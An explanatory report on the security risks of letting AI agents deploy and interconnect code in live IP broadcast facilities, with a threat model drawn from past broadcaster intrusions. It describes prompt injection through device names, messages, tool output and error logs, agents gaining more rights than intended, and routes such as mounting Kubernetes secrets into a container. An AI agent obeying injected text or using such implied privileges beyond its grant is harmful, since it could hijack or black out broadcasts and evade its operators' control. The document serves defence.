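# Security risks of letting an AI agent deploy and interconnect new code in a live broadcast network

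## How a live broadcast network runs on software and what the AI agent does in it

A live broadcast network is the computers, links and control software that carry and process programmes during transmission. For most of television's history it consisted of special-purpose equipment, with separate boxes to mix the cameras, add graphics and compress the result for the transmitter. Broadcasters are now replacing those boxes with software on ordinary servers, and several vendors offer AI agents that install and connect this software when somebody describes in plain language what a production needs. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools to reach a goal.

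The AI agent can deploy new code in a network whose output reaches the public within seconds. If it makes a mistake or an outsider influences it, the damage may reach the on-air path, the chain of equipment and software whose output viewers are receiving now. As of December 2026, no attack on a broadcaster through a code-deploying agent appears to have become public. Evidence of how serious the risk is therefore comes from intrusions into broadcasters by other routes, agents running in other companies' production systems, and experiments.

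### From cables to shared memory

From the 1990s, studios moved video over the Serial Digital Interface (SDI), which uses a coaxial cable to carry one video signal, with its sound and a little data, in one direction. The cables ran to a router, a large switch with a socket for every source and every destination. Cameras and monitors from different makers worked together because they all used SDI. The wiring also provided some security without anyone having to plan for it, because a new piece of equipment could reach only what an engineer had physically plugged it into.

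SMPTE ST 2110, a family of standards from the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers, moved those signals onto IP networks, the kind that also carry web pages and email. A device sends video, audio and data such as captions as separate streams of packets, and switches deliver each stream to the receivers that request it. One link carries many signals, and a facility expands by adding switches instead of running more cable.

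Separate streams need a common clock, which the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) provides, or the commentator's voice drifts out of sync with the picture. One device serves as the reference clock and sends time messages across the network. Every other device measures the messages' delay and corrects its own clock to within about a microsecond. Senders stamp their packets with that time, and receivers use the stamps to line up the streams.

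Engineers also cannot trace a stream by following a cable, so the network needs a way to track which devices exist and which stream goes where. NMOS, a set of open specifications from the Advanced Media Workflow Association, provides one. Each device registers itself and its inputs and outputs in a directory, and a controller then tells a receiver which stream to take. NMOS is part of the control plane, the interfaces that control what runs and what connects to what, which is separate from the links that carry pictures and sound. An intruder on the network can abuse NMOS and PTP if engineers have left them unprotected.

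All this takes a lot of configuration. In *Leveraging Multi-Agent AI Systems for SMPTE ST 2110 Broadcast Automation*, Mulagada (2025) lists manual metadata tracking and error-prone device configuration among the persistent problems of ST 2110, and proposes a system of several AI agents to address them.

The next step replaces dedicated hardware with media functions, pieces of software that each do one job on live video or audio, such as mixing, captioning or encoding. Engineers usually package each function as a container, which holds the program and its libraries and runs partly separated from other containers on the same machine. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, has drawn up a reference design for such studios called the Dynamic Media Facility. Brightwell, Poulin and Vermost explain in *The EBU Dynamic Media Facility the Second Wave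 of Live-IP Media Production* (2025) that its media functions run on one common container platform, and that an operator can start them wherever computing power, storage and bandwidth are free, on the premises or in a cloud.

Two functions on the same server could exchange video as ST 2110 packets, but both would spend processor time wrapping and unwrapping every frame. The Media eXchange Layer (MXL), which is open-source software, avoids this by letting media functions share video and audio through common memory. One function writes a frame into a ring buffer, a fixed row of memory slots in which new frames replace the oldest, and any other function can read it in place. According to *Shared Memory Model*, part of the MXL project's documentation, each signal, or flow, has its own folder of memory-mapped files, along with a description in NMOS format, inside a base folder (the "MXL domain").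 Each unit of media, or grain, carries an index that counts from the starting point of PTP time, according to NewscastStudio's *Understanding the Media Exchange Layer* (2025). *The Media eXchange Layer (MXL)*, by Trussart, Edwards and colleagues, describes how MXL connects servers through remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card reads or writes the other machine's memory directly. Connecting functions is now a matter of which files each program may open, rather than of cabling.

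TAG Video Systems' *MXL Technical Guide* (2026) arranges the parts in three layers. The top layer contains NMOS, orchestration and connection management, the middle layer is MXL, and the bottom layer contains the servers, the containers and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across a group of machines. ST 2110 remains in use for transport between physical devices.

The Linux Foundation (2025) announced MXL in April 2025 with the EBU and the North American Broadcasters Association, and version 1.0 followed in early 2026. The Dynamic Media Facility, through which the industry intends to work out how media functions should be orchestrated, controlled and secured, is even less settled. In NewscastStudio's *MXL skipped the standards process and that may need to change* (2026), Olivier Suard of the equipment maker Nevion said it "is still a concept, with many details still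 missing". Russell Trafford-Jones of Techex, another supplier, wanted mature orchestration and consistent monitoring before anyone treats it as infrastructure. Agent vendors are therefore automating a layer before broadcasters have agreed on its rules.

Software production is well past the trial stage. The Swedish public broadcaster SVT started its Neo project in 2018 to build a live platform made entirely of software on standard servers, according to SVG Europe's *Getting set for the Winter Olympics*. SVT then used Neo to make more than 150 sports programmes, totalling over 800 hours, from the 2026 Winter Olympics. IBC, which organises the annual broadcast trade show in Amsterdam, reported these figures when the EBU gave SVT its technology award for the system.

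*Producing the Winter Olympics in a software-based environment* (Dennis Buhr, SVT, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which ten software-based production setups and eight streaming channels on standard servers worked beside SVT's existing SDI and ST 2110 equipment. Signals moved between them over SRT, a protocol for sending video across unreliable networks such as the public internet. SVT deliberately limited the configuration to what this kind of production needed, although the platform could have done more. The hardest problems involved people more than streams or graphics processors. Colleagues had to learn to trace faults in software, and they wanted to know what would happen if it crashed and who would answer the phone at three in the morning.

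Buhr describes no AI agent in these productions. People planned them and allocated the resources from a browser page. Neo is therefore good evidence that live production can run on software at scale, but it is not evidence for or against using agents. SVT's restraint about scope is also hard to reconcile with agent vendors' promise that a crew can have a new function whenever it thinks of one.

### Why broadcasters want an agent, and one request to follow

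The main motive for using an agent is to save labour. In *MXL is the foundation. Here's what it takes to build the house*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Simone D'Antone of AWS and Mike Cronk of TVU Networks, a maker of live video systems, imagine a regional network preparing to show a college basketball game. Before the game, a specialist spends six to eight hours routing camera feeds to the cloud, setting the parameters of each software function and checking that the encoder at the arena works with the mixer at the other end. D'Antone and Cronk estimate that for a 90-minute production, setup costs about $890 and computing about $15.

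Both firms sell such systems. AWS rents out the computing, and the article later promotes TVU's MediaMesh platform. The figures come from research at more than ten production organisations, but D'Antone and Cronk don't name them or describe a method. The exact ratio is therefore weakly supported, but the general point that configuring costs far more than computing fits what Mulagada and others report about ST 2110.

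D'Antone and Cronk propose better long-distance links and automatic discovery, not an AI agent. The encoder at the arena would register itself and the crew would pick it from a list. They expect this to cut setup to thirty minutes, which would cost between $55 and $75 at the same hourly rate. Agent vendors also want to cut the cost of setup. The software company swXtch.io, for example, says its agent abbe spares operators from configuring networks, cloud infrastructure, computing resources and AI software, according to TV Tech's *swXtch.io to Unveil 'abbe' AI-Based Broadcast Engineer for Live Media at IBC2026* (2026). Both approaches also remove some human review. During those six hours of setup, a specialist looked at every connection before it went live, which worked to some extent as a security check, although nobody designed it as one.

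Two hours before kick-off, the producer at a regional sports channel might learn that many of tonight's viewers speak Polish and want translated captions under the live picture, which the channel has never done before. An operator types a request to the agent for live Polish captions of the commentary on the preview monitor before the match starts. The new function has to take in the programme video and the commentary audio, turn the speech into text, translate it, draw it onto the picture and send the captioned video to the preview monitor, a screen only the control-room crew can see. If the captions look right, the producer will want to put them on air.

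The request is ordinary for 2026. Winslow (2026), in *CAMB.AI Unveils Multilingual Broadcasting AI Agent at IBC2026*, reports on a commercial product for real-time multilingual broadcasting in live production. The difficulty is that two hours is plenty of time for an agent to produce a working caption function but rather little for a person to examine one.

### How a request becomes running code

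An orchestrator, the software that starts, places and connects media functions, sits between the agent and the servers. The agent may drive the orchestrator from outside, or a vendor may build the two as one product; swXtch.io describes abbe as an orchestration layer that works across several clouds. An outside agent commonly connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give an agent access to tools and data. A tool here is one operation with a name and a fixed form for its inputs. The language model produces the name and inputs as text, the program around the model makes the call, and the result comes back as text for the model to work from. The model affects the broadcast through the control plane, so the pictures and sound do not have to pass through it.

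For the caption request the work goes through six steps.

1. Request. The operator describes the outcome and says nothing about servers, formats or libraries.
2. Plan. The agent looks up which signals exist, for instance in the NMOS directory, and which servers have room. It settles on one container with access to a graphics processor, two inputs and one output.
3. Code or configuration. If the channel already owns a caption function, the agent writes only a settings file for it. If not, it writes a program, a list of the outside libraries the program needs, and instructions for the orchestrator.
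4. Build. An automatic build system downloads the libraries and packs everything into a container image, the file from which a container starts.
5. Deployment. The orchestrator picks a machine, starts the container and gives it memory, processor time and network access.
6. Connection. The function starts to read the programme video and the commentary audio, and the orchestrator or an NMOS controller sends its output to the preview monitor.

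Services that follow a very similar sequence are already on sale for web and streaming software. Eyevinn Technology, a Swedish video consultancy, runs Open Source Cloud, which hosts open-source programs for its customers. *How to Deploy Your Vibe-Coded App to Production* (Birmé, 2026), by Eyevinn's technology chief, walks through an example in which an agent has just written a web application. The user asks for a database. The agent calls a tool and about thirty seconds later has the database's address and password, which it puts into a settings store. The password appears in the conversation in plain text. The user then gives the location of the source code, and the agent calls a second tool. The platform builds the application and returns a public web address. On request, the agent also attaches a domain name and fetches the last twenty lines of the log. Birmé counts four exchanges between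 user and agent for the whole job.

Engineers used to make such changes through infrastructure as code. With a tool such as Terraform, a person writes files that describe the servers and connections wanted, has the tool list what would change, and reads that list before applying it. These stages matter for security, but Open Source Cloud's *Infrastructure-as-Code Was Built for Humans. AI Agents Need Infrastructure-as-Tools* presents their removal as the selling point: "No config files. No state management. No plan/apply cycle." The same article concedes that infrastructure as code is still the right choice for changes that a team reviews. A live broadcast network seems likely to have many such changes. An agent with direct tools can still work under review, but somebody has to add the review step because the tools no longer include it.

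Open Source Cloud describes a loop in which the agent writes code, deploys it, reads the logs when an error occurs, repairs the code and deploys it again, with no person involved in the mechanical steps. The caption function could therefore go through several versions within the two hours, and the one the producer finally sees on the preview monitor may differ considerably from the one an engineer glanced at earlier.

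### Five degrees of autonomy

The table sorts products by how much of this chain the agent may carry out itself.

| Degree of autonomy | What the agent does | In the caption example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggesting settings | Proposes values that a person then enters | Recommends a server and a caption delay |
| 2. Changing settings | Alters or operates functions that already exist | Switches an existing caption function to Polish |
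| 3. Deploying from a catalogue | Starts software that somebody has built and listed beforehand | Starts a stock caption function |
| 4. Connecting functions | Chooses which signals go in and where the output goes | Feeds in the video and commentary, and sends the result to preview |
| 5. Writing and deploying new functions | Produces a new program, builds it and runs it | Writes a caption function because nothing in the catalogue fits |

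The scale measures how much the agent does, which is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. An agent that can only reconnect existing functions may put the wrong picture on air in a second. An agent that writes new programs but can send their output only to a preview monitor may be safer, if that separation holds. A product also doesn't have to gain abilities in the order of the scale. It can be able to connect functions but not to deploy any.

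What follows goes by the makers' own descriptions, most of which are marketing.

Agents pose the least risk when they can only read information and give advice. Open Source Cloud, a competitor of the web-hosting company Vercel, describes Vercel's MCP server as read-only, letting an agent read logs and project data and browse the documentation. This example comes from web hosting, not broadcasting, but it shows what an agent can do without write access.

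In broadcasting, AI agents more commonly operate existing software than write new code. Wowza, which makes streaming server software, documents an MCP server that lets a user start applications, manage live streams and view statistics in plain language. The most ambitious demonstration came from a 2025 IBC project led by the British broadcasters ITN, BBC and Channel 4. IBC's *AI Agent Assistants for Live Production* (2025) describes a voice-controlled "AI Assistant Director" that ran a live news broadcast from end to end by coordinating specialist agents, including those for audio, graphics, the running order and transmission. The project team had built those agents beforehand, and by IBC's description the assistant gave them work but did not write new ones. It therefore operated existing functions, though these included transmission. IBC presents the result as a system rather than a product,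 and a trade show demonstration gives little evidence of how it would behave on an ordinary night with a tired crew.

Both swXtch.io products, the AI Router and abbe, deploy and connect software. The company introduced the AI Router at the 2026 NAB Show. An operator describes a need in a chat window, and the product designs and deploys a chain of AI models for live audio and video, according to TV Tech's *swXtch.io Introduces the swXtch AI Router for Live Media Workflows*. The agent picks models built by others from a curated catalogue, routes live signals into them and delivers the output in the formats the operator needs. It can also use a company's Microsoft Teams messages and email as context, which could expose it to prompt injection, an attack in which outside text steers an agent. Abbe, announced in September 2026, takes a description of the desired result and deploys the underlying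 infrastructure and networking as well as the software. It chooses where each job runs based on cost and delay. swXtch.io describes abbe as deploying software, which would place it among the systems that select and connect existing components, but a buyer should still ask the company whether it ever generates code.

The 2026 IBC project with the Malaysian broadcaster Astro, Britain's ITV and the consultancy TCS aims to connect systems on a larger scale. IBC's *AI for Live Sports and Beyond* (2026) describes agents that make several changes to a live stream at once, including translation and personalisation. Lekshmy Sasidharan of TCS told IBC that the industry has moved from assistive uses, such as a chatbot that finds a clip, to augmentative ones, such as making highlights, and is now entering an autonomous phase in which agents make decisions and connect across several systems. In her example,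 which resembles the caption request, the orchestrating agent has a story translated into Tamil, Malaysian and Chinese, and a person validates the final output. Someone who reads Tamil can confirm that the translation is good without learning anything about the program that produced it.

Among these makers, only Eyevinn describes the whole chain from new code to running service. When it first connected Open Source Cloud to agents in July 2025, it advertised deployment from a catalogue, where a user asks for a video streaming service for a company event and the agent sets one up from ready-made parts (Eyevinn, 2025). By March 2026, Birmé was describing how the agent that wrote an application could also put it into production. Reaching the fifth degree takes two products, a coding agent such as Claude Code to write the program and Open Source Cloud to supply the tools to run it.

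Eyevinn showcases Streaming Tech TV+, a streaming platform that one developer built in 36 hours by directing six agents. The agents wrote the code, created the databases and storage, and connected the services. According to Open Source Cloud, the platform has more than 15,000 lines of code and uses 13 hosted services, including video conversion and automatic subtitles. This is the nearest thing to a working precedent for the caption request, but the two differ considerably. The services Open Source Cloud lists prepare and package video for streaming, while a vision mixer in the middle of a match has a timing tolerance of only a few milliseconds.

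*Deploy Your App and Add an AI Agent to Ship Tickets* describes a different Open Source Cloud feature, in which agents write code but only a person can accept it. A user files a request for a change to an application. One agent breaks the request into tasks, another writes the code and proposes it as a change, and a third checks the proposal against the request before a person decides whether to accept it. Eyevinn therefore sells one route on which an agent can deploy code it has just written and another on which it must wait for a human. A broadcaster that buys "an agent on Open Source Cloud" would need to know which one it is getting.

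Eyevinn's media engine Strom is harder to classify. It assembles and runs live media pipelines from ready-made blocks, including mixers, encoders and SRT inputs, and Eyevinn's live production platform Open Live uses it to process media. According to the README of *Strom*, AI assistants can control these pipelines through MCP. An assistant can therefore at least change settings, and it can also connect functions if it is allowed to assemble the blocks. The README lists login and access keys as optional, so whoever installs Strom has to decide whether a stranger on the network could control it too.

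Strom also complicates the scale's distinction. According to the README, Claude Code wrote the engine, and Eyevinn prefers outside contributions to be AI-written too. A channel that runs Strom therefore has AI-written code in its production chain even if no agent deploys anything. Strom's code has had more time and testing than a caption function that an agent wrote forty minutes ago, which has one user and no history. It goes through automated tests before each release, and other users run the same version.

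How much the agent has to build for the caption request depends on what the channel already has. If its catalogue contains a speech-to-text function that handles Polish, the agent only needs to start and connect it. If the catalogue has a function that produces captions only in English, the agent might configure a second function for translation, write a short program to join the two, or write the whole thing from scratch. In every case the operator types the same sentence and sees the same captioned picture on the preview monitor, so the operator can't tell from the screen whether new code is running unless the system is set up to report it.

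## Mapping what can be attacked, by whom and with what result

The preview monitor doesn't show what the caption function can reach, so someone has to work that out before the agent gets any rights. Security engineers call the result a threat model. To build one, a small group from engineering, production and IT writes down what the channel most needs to protect and who could damage it. The group then follows one real job, such as the Polish captions, from the typed request to the screen and marks every point where text, code or a credential arrives from outside the channel's control. Beside each mark, they note what an intruder would gain there and what viewers would notice.

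Anyone mapping the possible attacks needs an accurate description of the network before they start, and many companies lack one. *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (2017) summarises a talk by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, about an attack on a French broadcaster. One of the ten remedies it lists is up-to-date documentation, so that an attacker doesn't have a better description of the network than the head of IT. An agent makes documentation harder to keep current because every deployment changes the network. The channel should redo the map whenever the agent gains a right or a new source to read. It should also guard the map as closely as its passwords, since the map would be just as useful to an intruder.

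### What is worth protecting

Most channels would rank continuity of transmission as the most important thing to protect. On 12 October 2026, an attack disabled the entire network of WHIZ, a broadcaster in Zanesville, Ohio (WHIZ, 2026). Its radio stations broadcast static, its live television programmes stopped, and staff lost email, phones and, for a time, their saved footage. The station manager, Bob Backman, said they had to create every system from scratch. More than three weeks later, all three radio stations were back on air, but the phones were still down. WHIZ's account does not identify the attacker or explain how the attacker got in.

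Having its programmes replaced by an intruder's may harm a channel more than going off air. On 18 January 2026 intruders replaced the programmes of several Iranian state channels carried on the Badr satellite, according to The Record's *Iranian state TV feed reportedly hijacked to air anti-regime messages*. Viewers saw two clips of the exiled crown prince, Reza Pahlavi, and a graphic urging soldiers not to point their weapons at the people (The Independent, 2026). ThaiCERT's *Hacktivist Group Hijacks Iranian State TV Signal to Broadcast Protest Footage* (2026) reports that the takeover lasted about ten minutes. Six weeks later intruders put a message on Pakistan's Geo News as the 9 p.m. bulletin began, when the channel has its largest worldwide audience, according to its statement in The News' *Geo News broadcast faces disruptions, channel distances from hacked message*. The next day a group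 claimed to have hacked India's ABP News, according to Arab News' *‘Pakistan Cyber Force’ group hacks India’s ABP News*.

According to published accounts, the Iranian and Geo takeovers happened at the satellite feed, downstream of the studio. If that is right, no limit on an agent in the control room would have prevented them. They are still evidence of the effects a false picture can have, and a reason to include systems outside the building when mapping what can be attacked.

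Staying on air can also conflict with keeping false material off the air, since the quickest way to remove a false picture is to cut the feed. A channel has to decide in advance who may do that.

Emergency alerts need a separate entry because the harm can spread beyond the channel. American radio and television stations carry official warnings through the Emergency Alert System (EAS). *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), published by the US broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes two dangers, a false alert that causes panic and a real alert that never reaches the public. Part of the system relies on sound. Stations monitor one another for tones that encode the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time, and they pass matching alerts down what the FCC calls a "daisy chain". A faulty or compromised audio function that put out a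 complete set of codes could therefore, in principle, set off equipment at other stations. The FCC has proposed that stations authenticate every alert before transmitting it.

Unreleased feeds are easy to overlook. They include cameras running before the programme starts, interviews under embargo and commentators chatting off air. Many outside companies handle such material. NewscastStudio's *Navigating cybersecurity standards for media companies* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 production, editorial, post-production and distribution firms take part in a security programme linked to the Motion Picture Association. If the caption function sends the commentary to an outside transcription service, that service receives whatever the open microphone picks up, including remarks that never go to air.

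Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, belong on the list because they give access to everything else. The agent's chat history also needs protection because passwords can end up in it, as one did in the Open Source Cloud example.

### Who might cause the damage

States are the most patient attackers. In the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), France formally blamed the sabotage of TV5Monde on Russia's GRU, which used the hacking group APT28. TV5Monde's director-general, Yves Bigot, said in the BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'* that he had "absolutely no idea" why the Russians chose his network. Officials in London thought the attack was most likely a test of cyber-weapons. A channel therefore shouldn't assume that foreign intelligence services have no reason to attack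 it.

Criminals usually want a ransom. The FCC's *Best Practices for Defending Against Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes recent incidents at small and medium-sized communications companies, and Mayer Brown's *FCC Urges Communications Providers to Strengthen Ransomware Defenses* (2026) reports a fourfold increase in ransomware attacks on the sector since 2021. That figure covers communications companies generally, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals attack broadcasters. Still, a channel about to show a live match has an unusually strong reason to pay quickly.

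Pranksters and political activists want airtime. The FCC's examples go back more than a decade and include hoax broadcasts about a zombie attack and false alerts to cable subscribers about a "radiological hazard".

Many of the insiders with access to live production systems are temporary. Grieveson, security chief at the firm ThingsRecon, describes media events where freelancers, remote teams and suppliers share tools, reuse credentials and stay on access lists after they leave. His employer has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but short contracts and hurried setups are certainly common in live production. Someone who can't operate a vision mixer gains little from an old login to one, but can use an old login to an agent by describing what they want.

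A supplier can unknowingly give an attacker a way in. At TV5Monde the intruders used seven points of entry, and one of their targets was a Dutch company that supplied the studios' remote-controlled cameras. The EBU's *Vulnerability Management for Media Companies and Media System Vendors* reports that media companies increasingly rely on third parties for their systems while moving production onto ordinary IT connected to the public internet, which is a reason to expect more such attacks. With a code-writing agent, the suppliers also include the company that runs the model, the operators of any outside tools and the developers of every library in the new program.

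The last entry involves no attacker. The agent may confuse "preview" with "programme", or restart a server to free its graphics processor while the live mixer is running there. Agents in other companies' production systems have already done damage of this kind. In May 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI agents with five partner agencies (CISA, 2026). The risks it lists include privilege escalation, where an agent ends up with more rights than anyone meant to give it; emergent behaviours, which nobody designed; and accountability gaps, where it is unclear who answers for the result.

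A broadcast can cause harm without an intruder. In 2023, more than 500 American noncommercial radio stations aired a programme containing Emergency Alert System (EAS) tones although there was no emergency. The programme's distributor later agreed to pay $86,400, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *American Public Media Settles With FCC Over False EAS Tones* (2026). An agent that assembles sound from an archive could easily make the same mistake.

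### Seventy-five days inside TV5Monde

The attack on TV5Monde shows what skilled intruders had to do to silence a network without an agent's help. According to ANSSI's chronology in *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack*, the intruders logged in on 23 January 2015 to a server that journalists used for sending in material. The server accepted remote logins from the internet with a default username and password, but they abandoned it because it had no connection to the internal network. They returned with an outside company's account on TV5Monde's VPN, an encrypted connection for remote users. In early February they scanned the internal network and found two Windows machines that controlled cameras. On 11 February they used one of these to create a new administrator account.

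From 16 February to 25 March, the attackers searched internal systems, including the IT department's wiki, for words such as "pass", "VPN" and "video". They collected passwords and checked that each one still worked.

The attackers began the sabotage on the evening of 8 April. At 19:57 they changed the network settings of the encoders, the machines that prepare programmes for transmission, but the changes would take effect only when a technician restarted the machines. About an hour later they took over the website and social media accounts. At 21:48 they erased the built-in software of switches and routers, and screens went black.

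The accounts differ on details. Bigot told the BBC he heard at 20:40 that all 12 channels had gone dark, but ANSSI says one channel, launched that day, stayed on air. ANSSI's sequence is safer to follow because the agency took the final commands from the network's own logs.

The launch probably saved the company, because technicians were still in the building for it and one of them found the machine running the attack and disconnected it from the internet. The first channel returned at 05:25 and others followed that morning. Bigot estimated that the station had been a couple of hours from total loss. The attack cost €5 million in the first year, and new protection cost more than €3 million every year after that.

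The encoder settings are especially relevant to anyone considering an agent. The damage was already there but not yet visible, and a routine restart would have triggered it. An agent that writes a faulty settings file could accidentally create the same problem, and the preview monitor would show a good picture until the next restart.

### The hijacked Barix equipment

The people who hijacked American radio stations in 2025 needed much less effort. Many stations use Barix devices, which carry audio over IP networks, to link the studio to the transmitter. In November 2025 the FCC warned that intruders had often got into improperly secured Barix equipment and reconfigured it to play their own audio (Avett and Sharbaugh, *FCC Alerts Broadcasters of Cybersecurity Threat*, 2025). The targeted devices had short passwords and were connected directly to the public internet, according to a notice from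 a broadcast engineers' society (SBE Chapter 36, *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices*, 2025). Listeners heard alert tones and obscene language.

In Houston, racist audio replaced KFNC's commentary on an American football game on 23 November. The station was transmitting from its backup site because a power outage the day before had damaged equipment at the tower site, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025). At WRIQ, a public station in Richmond, Virginia, silence on the main feed triggered a backup audio source that carried a loop of false alert tones and a racist song. Radio World's *FCC Warns of Cybersecurity Risks After Texas, Virginia Breaches* reports that both stations identified the backup equipment as the weak point.

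The map has to include backups, because they tend to get less attention than the main chain and go to air when something else has failed. If an automatic changeover can select the output that feeds the preview monitor, that output is part of the on-air path, however it is labelled.

The FCC responded with binding rules that took effect on 29 September 2026, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *NASBA, NAB Team For Advice On FCC EAS Cybersecurity Rule Compliance* (2026). Stations must replace default passwords with strong ones of at least 15 characters or use an adequate alternative, install security patches promptly, and put a firewall or similar barrier in front of remote management. The rules cover alert equipment, studio-to-transmitter links and any "remotely managed equipment that routes, processes, or inserts content" into the programme stream. That wording seems broad enough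 to include a server running an agent's caption function at an American station.

In May 2026 Barix announced a framework that lets customers use Anthropic's Claude models to write applications for four devices in its FLEXA range, including a broadcast codec, according to 4rfv's *Barix Brings AI-Driven Customization to InfoComm* (2026). The hijackings involved poor passwords and exposed connections, not AI-written code, and the hijacked devices were not necessarily FLEXA models. Barix's chief executive, Reto Brader, expects customers to keep buying ready-made software for mainstream jobs such as encoding, and to use the AI framework for needs too specific to justify a programmer's fee. He also said that customers no longer need to be programming experts. Customers without that expertise may not be able to judge the security of what they install.

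### Where outsiders enter the caption request

Although the operator requests the Polish captions in a single typed sentence, an outsider has several ways to attack the task. At the request stage, the main one is through the operator's login. Another is through any text the operator pastes in from elsewhere, such as a supplier's email with the correct spelling of players' names.

While planning, the agent reads the names and descriptions that devices have registered in the NMOS directory. Anyone who controls a device, or can register a false one, can choose that text. The agent may also read web documentation, staff messages and output from outside tools, and it may copy a pattern from any of these sources when it writes the program. The build system then downloads libraries, a base container image and perhaps models for speech recognition and translation, all made by third parties.

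Deployment requires credentials, namely the key the agent uses to control the orchestrator and perhaps another for an online translation service. Once connected, the function receives the programme itself, whose content outsiders can also influence. For example, a supporter can hold up a banner, or a guest can speak into the commentator's microphone. If the function fails, the agent reads the error log, which may contain text from any of these sources, and writes a new version.

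The table lists attacks inferred from how the parts fit together, not attacks that have happened. Its last column assumes that the captions have gone to air or that the intruder has got past the separation between preview and programme.

| Entry point | What it gives the attacker | What viewers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's login | Everything the agent may do, in plain language | Anything up to a replaced picture or a black screen |
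| Device names, documents and messages the agent reads | Influence over the source, server or library it picks | Captions for the wrong programme, or a wrong source |
| Results from an outside tool | The same influence, plus sight of what the agent sends to the tool | The same, or nothing if the aim is to spy |
| Libraries and container images | Code that runs with the caption function's rights | Altered captions, a frozen picture, or nothing while the code copies feeds |
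| Speech and translation models | Control over the wording in chosen situations | A changed name or an inserted slogan |
| Key to the orchestrator | Power to stop or reconnect functions without going through the agent | A black screen or someone else's pictures |
| Online translation service or its key | A copy of the commentary; whoever controls the service also controls the returned text | False or abusive captions |
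| Speech and writing in the programme | A chance to steer the captions, if a language model translates them | False or abusive captions |
| Error logs | A chance to instruct the agent after a person has looked at the code | The effects of a version nobody has examined |

Spying through an outside tool or library may change nothing on screen, in which case a producer can't detect it by watching the monitor.

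Code that gets inside the network can also exploit weaknesses in its design. *Designing Secure ST 2110 Systems* (2026) identifies two: the media streams have no built-in authentication, and everything depends on PTP for synchronisation. ST 2110 therefore gives a receiver no way to detect that its video is coming from the wrong sender, and a program that can disturb the shared PTP clock can disrupt devices it has no other connection to.

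### What an agent adds to these old attacks

An agent would most obviously make an attack faster. At TV5Monde, nearly two hours passed between the first sabotage and the black screens, and the technician used the hours that followed to find the right machine. An agent can issue a long series of commands within seconds. It could also shorten the preparation, since TV5Monde's intruders spent more than five weeks searching internal systems and testing passwords. An intruder who takes over an agent with broad rights could ask it which encoders are on air and have it change them, using credentials that already work.

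That is possible only because one program holds so many rights. Software-based production was already concentrating control before anyone added a language model. At the 2026 Olympics, a single operator at the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada could augment the incoming streams from a laptop, according to the EBU's *tech-i* (2026). The EBU rightly presents this as an achievement, and coverage made this way drew peaks of nearly 500,000 viewers, but it also makes the laptop a target for theft. An agent increases the risk because an attacker may not need the laptop, only a way to get text into the model's input.

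The effect of new code on security is less clear. Widely used software attracts attackers, and one flaw exposes all its users at once. PHP2Shell, a critical flaw in the PHP programming language that became public in October 2026, led administrators to take websites offline. *How to Protect Your Station From PHP2Shell* (Langan, 2026) cites the engineer Jeff Geerling's point that millions of routers, device backends and embedded tools also use PHP. A caption program used by only one channel is a smaller target, but nobody will issue the warnings and patches for it that users of a popular product get. The channel may not even know that the program contains a component named in a public warning.

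### The case that automation is safer

A serious counterargument is that people configure equipment badly, and that the known broadcast intrusions are largely due to their omissions. TV5Monde had a default password on a server open to the internet, and many of its other passwords had gone unchanged for years. The Barix hijackings worked because of weak passwords, missing protection and delayed updates. The FCC emailed stations in April 2020 and issued public notices in August 2022 and November 2025 urging them to secure their equipment, but successful attacks continued into 2026. An automated system can generate a long, unique password for every device and block connections to the internet, and it won't skip these steps because a broadcast is about to start.

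The National Association of Broadcasters has petitioned to let stations handle emergency alerts in software, arguing that they could then install updates remotely without taking equipment offline. The association represents the companies that would save money from the change, but the claim is plausible because many stations have left old equipment unpatched.

The argument is strong for automation in general but weaker for an agent. A fixed deployment template can set good passwords and close unused connections the same way every time, without a language model. An agent may do this well in one deployment but leave a connection open in another because it inferred from an error message that this would fix a fault. One bad setting in a template reaches every machine, but an engineer can read the template once and correct it everywhere.

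Nobody appears to have measured whether agents or engineers make more dangerous configuration mistakes in a broadcast network. Judging by past intrusions, automating passwords, updates and firewalls would block the routes that intruders have used most often. A channel can get that benefit without letting an agent write the caption function. It could keep a tested Polish caption function in its catalogue and start it from a template, so that it needs the agent only for requests that nobody has prepared for.

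## Limiting what the agent may change

If the catalogue has no Polish caption function, the agent needs rights to build one, start it and connect it. Someone who steals the operator's login or plants malicious text in a device name can use all of those rights, and a mistake by the language model can do as much damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that CISA announced in May 2026, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

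What the agent can change usually depends on the orchestrator's rights, because the orchestrator carries out the agent's requests with its own credentials. An orchestrator that serves every production in the building must be able to start, stop and connect almost anything there. If it accepts any well-formed request from the agent, the agent can do all of this too, even if its own account has few rights.

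### What the orchestrator's credentials open

An orchestrator for live production typically needs some mix of the following credentials, and most of them give more than their names suggest.

- A cloud account rents machines and storage. It often also lets its holder attach a role, meaning a bundle of rights, to a new machine. Any program on that machine can then use the role, so permission to start machines can turn into permission to do whatever the most powerful available role allows.
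- A container cluster account starts and stops media functions.
- A code repository account changes programs and often the files that instruct the build system. The build system follows those files using its own credentials, so someone who can only edit text may end up able to publish and deploy software.
- Device control covers NMOS and the makers' own interfaces to mixers, encoders and routers. This credential can change the picture on air without any new code.
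- A secrets store holds passwords and keys for everything else.

The container account is the clearest example of one right implying others. Kubernetes groups containers into namespaces. An account that may start containers in a namespace can generally have Kubernetes put any secret in that namespace into a new container, even if the account has no right to read secrets directly. The program in the container can then print the secret to its log, which the agent reads as part of its job.

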